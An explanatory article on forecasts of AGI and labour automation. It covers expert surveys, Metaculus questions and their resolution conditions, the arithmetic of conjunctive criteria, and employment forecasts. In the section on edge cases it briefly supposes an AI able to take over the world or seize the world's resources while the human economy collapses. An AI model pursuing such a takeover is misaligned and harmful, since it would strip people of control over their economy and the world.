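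| | 10% chance (2023 survey) | 50% chance (2023 survey) | 50% chance (2022 survey) | 50% chance (2016 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 | 2061 |
| FAOL | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 | 2136 |

In all three surveys, researchers forecast full automation of labor (FAOL) more than 60 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

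Even with the same definition, forecasts depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents were given a probability, such as 50 per cent, and asked for a year, while the others were given a year and asked for a probability. The first group put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

### Possible explanations for the gap

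Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap between HLMI and FAOL, but they point out two differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That seems too small a difference to explain a 69-year gap, unless most respondents expected a catastrophe and left it out of only their HLMI answer.

The other, more promising difference is that before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They most often chose one in computing or mathematics, followed by the sciences and healthcare. Someone who has just thought about surgeons has a specific obstacle in mind, while the phrase "every task" may not bring any particular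 task to mind.

In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues add that people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Alternatively, respondents may have taken FAOL to require adoption, despite the instruction. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that respondents expected people to bar AI from at least one job somewhere, which would also mean they ignored the instruction.

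That mistake is easy to make. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, which is the opposite of what the question said. (Language models drafted most of the report and people checked it, so the slip may have been a machine's.)

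The published answers are not enough to tell which explanation is right. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents the FAOL question without the questions about particular jobs, and asking others it with a stronger reminder to ignore adoption.

### Surveys with other definitions

The abbreviation HLMI means different things in different surveys. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it stood for "human-level machine intelligence", defined as machines being collectively able to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The other survey's definition covers all tasks and compares machines with human workers in general, so dates from the two surveys are not directly comparable.

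A more recent survey also uses task coverage, with a limit on cost. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists answered questions in April and May 2026. AGI meant a commercially available system that could beat the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it could cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the same post describes the standard as "top human performance", which is higher than the 90th percentile.)

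The median expert's date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, was 2047. But both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, as judged by a majority of the panel. Experts gave that an 80 per cent chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 80 per cent of 50 per cent, or 40 per cent. By 2065, which was the experts' 75 per cent date, it is about 60 per cent. Without the assumption, the even-odds date is somewhere around 2057. (This is rough, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

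An easier economic standard gives a much earlier date. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers evaluated AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from an official American list. AI's success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030.

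Mertens and colleagues' date of 2030 and the panel's date of 2050 could both be right, because they rest on different standards. Mertens and colleagues require only work of minimally sufficient quality, on tasks that a language model could attempt. The panel's AGI has to beat nine out of ten professionals in every office occupation without costing too much. Anyone who quotes either date as the date for "automating office work" would leave out most of the conditions behind it.

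### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, opened two questions about AGI in 2020. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and the harder one is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). Each requires a single AI system to meet four conditions.

| Question | Condition | What it tests |
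|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Human-likeness (behaviour) |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on puzzles about what a word such as "it" refers to | Human-likeness (abilities) |
| Weakly general | Match the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, working from images of the exam | Human-likeness (abilities) |
| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Speed of learning |
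| General | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Human-likeness (behaviour) |
| General | Average 90% on an exam covering dozens of subjects, with at least 75% in each | Human-likeness (abilities) |
| General | Solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems at the first attempt | Useful skill |
| General | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions | Useful skill |

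None of the easier question's conditions resembles a job. Two of the harder question's conditions come close, although one is assembling a model car, which few employers need. Neither question measures task coverage, so a system could meet all eight conditions and still be unable to do most paid work.

Requiring a single system also matters. *When will the first general AI system be devised* specifies "a single unified software system", which rules out a separate chatbot, coding program and robot controller that share a brand name. According to The Decoder, the weakly general system must also be able to explain how it works.

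Both questions were still open on Metaculus in mid-2026. The median forecast for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. The median for general AI was 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

The Decoder reported that the easier question's median fell from 2050 in early 2020 to 2042, and later to January 2026. That month passed with the question still open. In late October 2025 the median was 17 October 2027, and by mid-2026 it had moved by only about six weeks. Over the same months, the median for general AI moved from June 2033 to November 2030. If forecasters had changed their minds only about how fast AI was improving, the easier question's median should have moved more too.

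The easier question's conditions may explain this, because they require steps that progress in AI does little to speed up. The Loebner competition has stopped running, so somebody would have to organise a similar test. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and training data drawn from much of the internet probably includes far more. Someone would also have to test a leading model on a video game from 1984.

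### Four conditions at 90 per cent

If a definition of AGI requires several conditions, the forecast date for meeting all of them is later than the date for meeting any one. Suppose each of four independent conditions has a 90 per cent chance of being met by the end of 2030. The chance that all four are met by then is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. For that chance to be 50 per cent, each condition would need a chance of about 84 per cent.

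Real conditions are not independent, because one advance in AI might help with all of them. If the four always succeeded or failed together, the combined chance would be 90 per cent. If no two of them ever failed together, it would be 60 per cent. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how the conditions are connected as well as how likely each one is.

The slowest condition can also set the date by itself. Suppose AI has already passed the long Turing test, the exam and the programming problems, but has only an even chance of assembling the model car by 2034. The median forecast for general AI is then 2034, even if the same system has been doing most of the country's office work since 2029. A robotics company could bring that date forward by several years by working on the model-car task.

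FAOL is an extreme case because it requires every occupation to be automatable. American labour statistics cover 830 occupations, according to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. If each had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being automatable by some date, the chance for all 830 would be 44 per cent. This reasoning could support a late date for FAOL, but it should have made researchers at least as cautious about HLMI, because there are far more tasks than occupations.

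### Edge cases and forecasting "in spirit"

Some forecasters object to using an adversarial Turing test to define AGI. A judge might still be able to recognise an AI long after it had transformed the economy or become able to take over the world. An AI might also pass the test and have little economic effect, because regulators kept it out of workplaces or it cost more than the people it would replace. Under this definition, a forecast depends on small details of the test, such as whether the judges know that the AI tends to answer too quickly.

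One group of forecasters who had used such a test replied that they knew it was imperfect. They had asked participants to interpret the definition "in spirit" to avoid awkward edge cases. This is sensible in a small group whose members have discussed what they mean by AGI. The average is harder for an outsider to interpret, because one participant may have been thinking of a machine that does most jobs and another of a machine that could seize power, and the average of their dates is not a forecast of either event.

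A later Metaculus question tried to be more precise. Its Turing test lasts at least two hours, and all the judges and human players must be experts on how AI systems fail. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 per cent of the human players. With five human players, half the judges must each rate it as more human than at least one of them. The rule defines a pass, but administrators would still have to decide whether the test was well designed.

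Precise wording also causes problems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". He also reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Better forecasters would predict more accurately when a system will meet Metaculus's four conditions, but they would not bring those conditions any closer to what people want to know.

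Traders can also bet on whether a system could meet a forecasting question's criteria for AGI without being AGI. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a tiny play-money market on Manifold, put the chance that it is at 76 per cent. When a system meets the Metaculus criteria, the market resolves according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling that system AGI, so traders are predicting one person's opinion of a future system.

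Another option is to drop the Turing test and forecast something easy to observe and hard to dispute, such as the first year in which the world uses 30 per cent more energy than in any previous year. This measure would also detect an AI that seized the world's resources while the human economy collapsed, which a forecast of economic growth might miss. But energy use could lag years behind an AI's abilities, so it would be a poor way to decide when to start preparing.

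### Legg's dates and Irving's argument

Shane Legg's forecasts are for minimal AGI, meaning AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. In September 2026 he gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2028, and in November a 65 per cent chance before 2028. "Before 2028" means by the end of 2027, but "by 2028" could include all of 2028. If he meant to include that year in September, then in November he both raised the probability and moved the deadline a year earlier.

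Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Legg's colleague Demis Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years. By AGI, Hassabis meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. His date is close to Legg's, but Legg's standard is what people typically do, while Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test".

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that vague definitions matter more as the target gets close. In mid-2026, Metaculus's median forecasts put weakly general AI about 14 months away and general AI about 52 months away, so the choice of question nearly quadrupled the wait. In 2016, when researchers thought HLMI was 45 years away, that gap of a little over three years would hardly have affected anyone's plans. In mid-2026, a government that needed two years to set up a regulator would have had it ready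 before general AI was expected, but not before weakly general AI was.

Being close to AGI does help forecasters, who can now test a current model and list what it still fails to do. In 2016 they had to imagine the systems they were arguing about. Todd recommends forecasting specific capabilities directly, such as when AI will be able to automate AI research or do most remote work as cheaply as a skilled person. Early in 2026 he estimated about a 25 per cent chance that AI research would be automated before 2029. That could happen before AI can do most other jobs, so the forecast does not depend on slower, unrelated progress.

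### What forecasters expect for jobs

Forecasts of employment seem to describe a different future from Legg's. In December 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' hub was that American employment would rise 1 per cent by 2027, then be down 0.5 per cent by 2030 and 4 per cent by 2035. If Legg is right, minimal AGI will probably arrive while employment is still growing.

Both could be right, because employment depends on adoption. One forecaster on the hub expects new companies built around AI to take several years to displace old ones. They point out that employment in photographic processing took five years, from 2010 to 2015, to fall by half, even though digital cameras had made most of the work obsolete. Forecasters also expect parents and schools to want human teachers, although researchers rate teaching as highly exposed to AI.

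A survey of economists separates capability from adoption more clearly. According to HCAMag, a human resources magazine, the median economist expected the share of American adults in work or looking for it to fall from 62.6 per cent to 61 per cent by 2030 and 58.3 per cent by 2050. When the economists assumed that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, their forecast for 2050 fell only to 55 per cent, which would leave more than half of adults in the labour force twenty years later.

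A far smaller group of 28 forecasters on Metaculus is much more pessimistic, predicting that 39.7 per cent of Americans will be employed five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60 per cent now. The median date for general AI is late 2030, and the hub's forecast for five years after that is that employment will be only 4 per cent lower. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Metaculus's own odds give about an even chance that general AI will not have arrived by late 2030. A median forecast can therefore show a small fall in employment even if nearly half of the possible outcomes are severe.

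### When the wording is the same

Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions explain "some, but not all" of the disagreement about dates. The best evidence that people also disagree for other reasons comes from asking different groups the same question. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and Anthropic's staff, and found that 91 per cent of the staff but only 39 per cent of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

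The groups were even further apart about their own work. More than half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current job by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. Although the wording was the same, a programmer and a nurse were predicting the automation of different jobs. The question about discoveries doesn't have that problem.

Sceptics do not have the better recent forecasting record, although Anthropic's staff have an interest in believing that AI will improve quickly. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts expected somewhat slower progress. Company leaders mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and what they promised within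 six months tended to take six to 18 months. With a similar delay, Hassabis's two to three years would become somewhat longer, but would still end well before 2050.

Sacher and colleagues also found that, among both the staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected more unemployment. The link was about equally strong in both groups, so they seem to agree fairly well about what capable AI would do to jobs. They disagree about how soon AI will be that capable, and a better definition of AGI would not change that.
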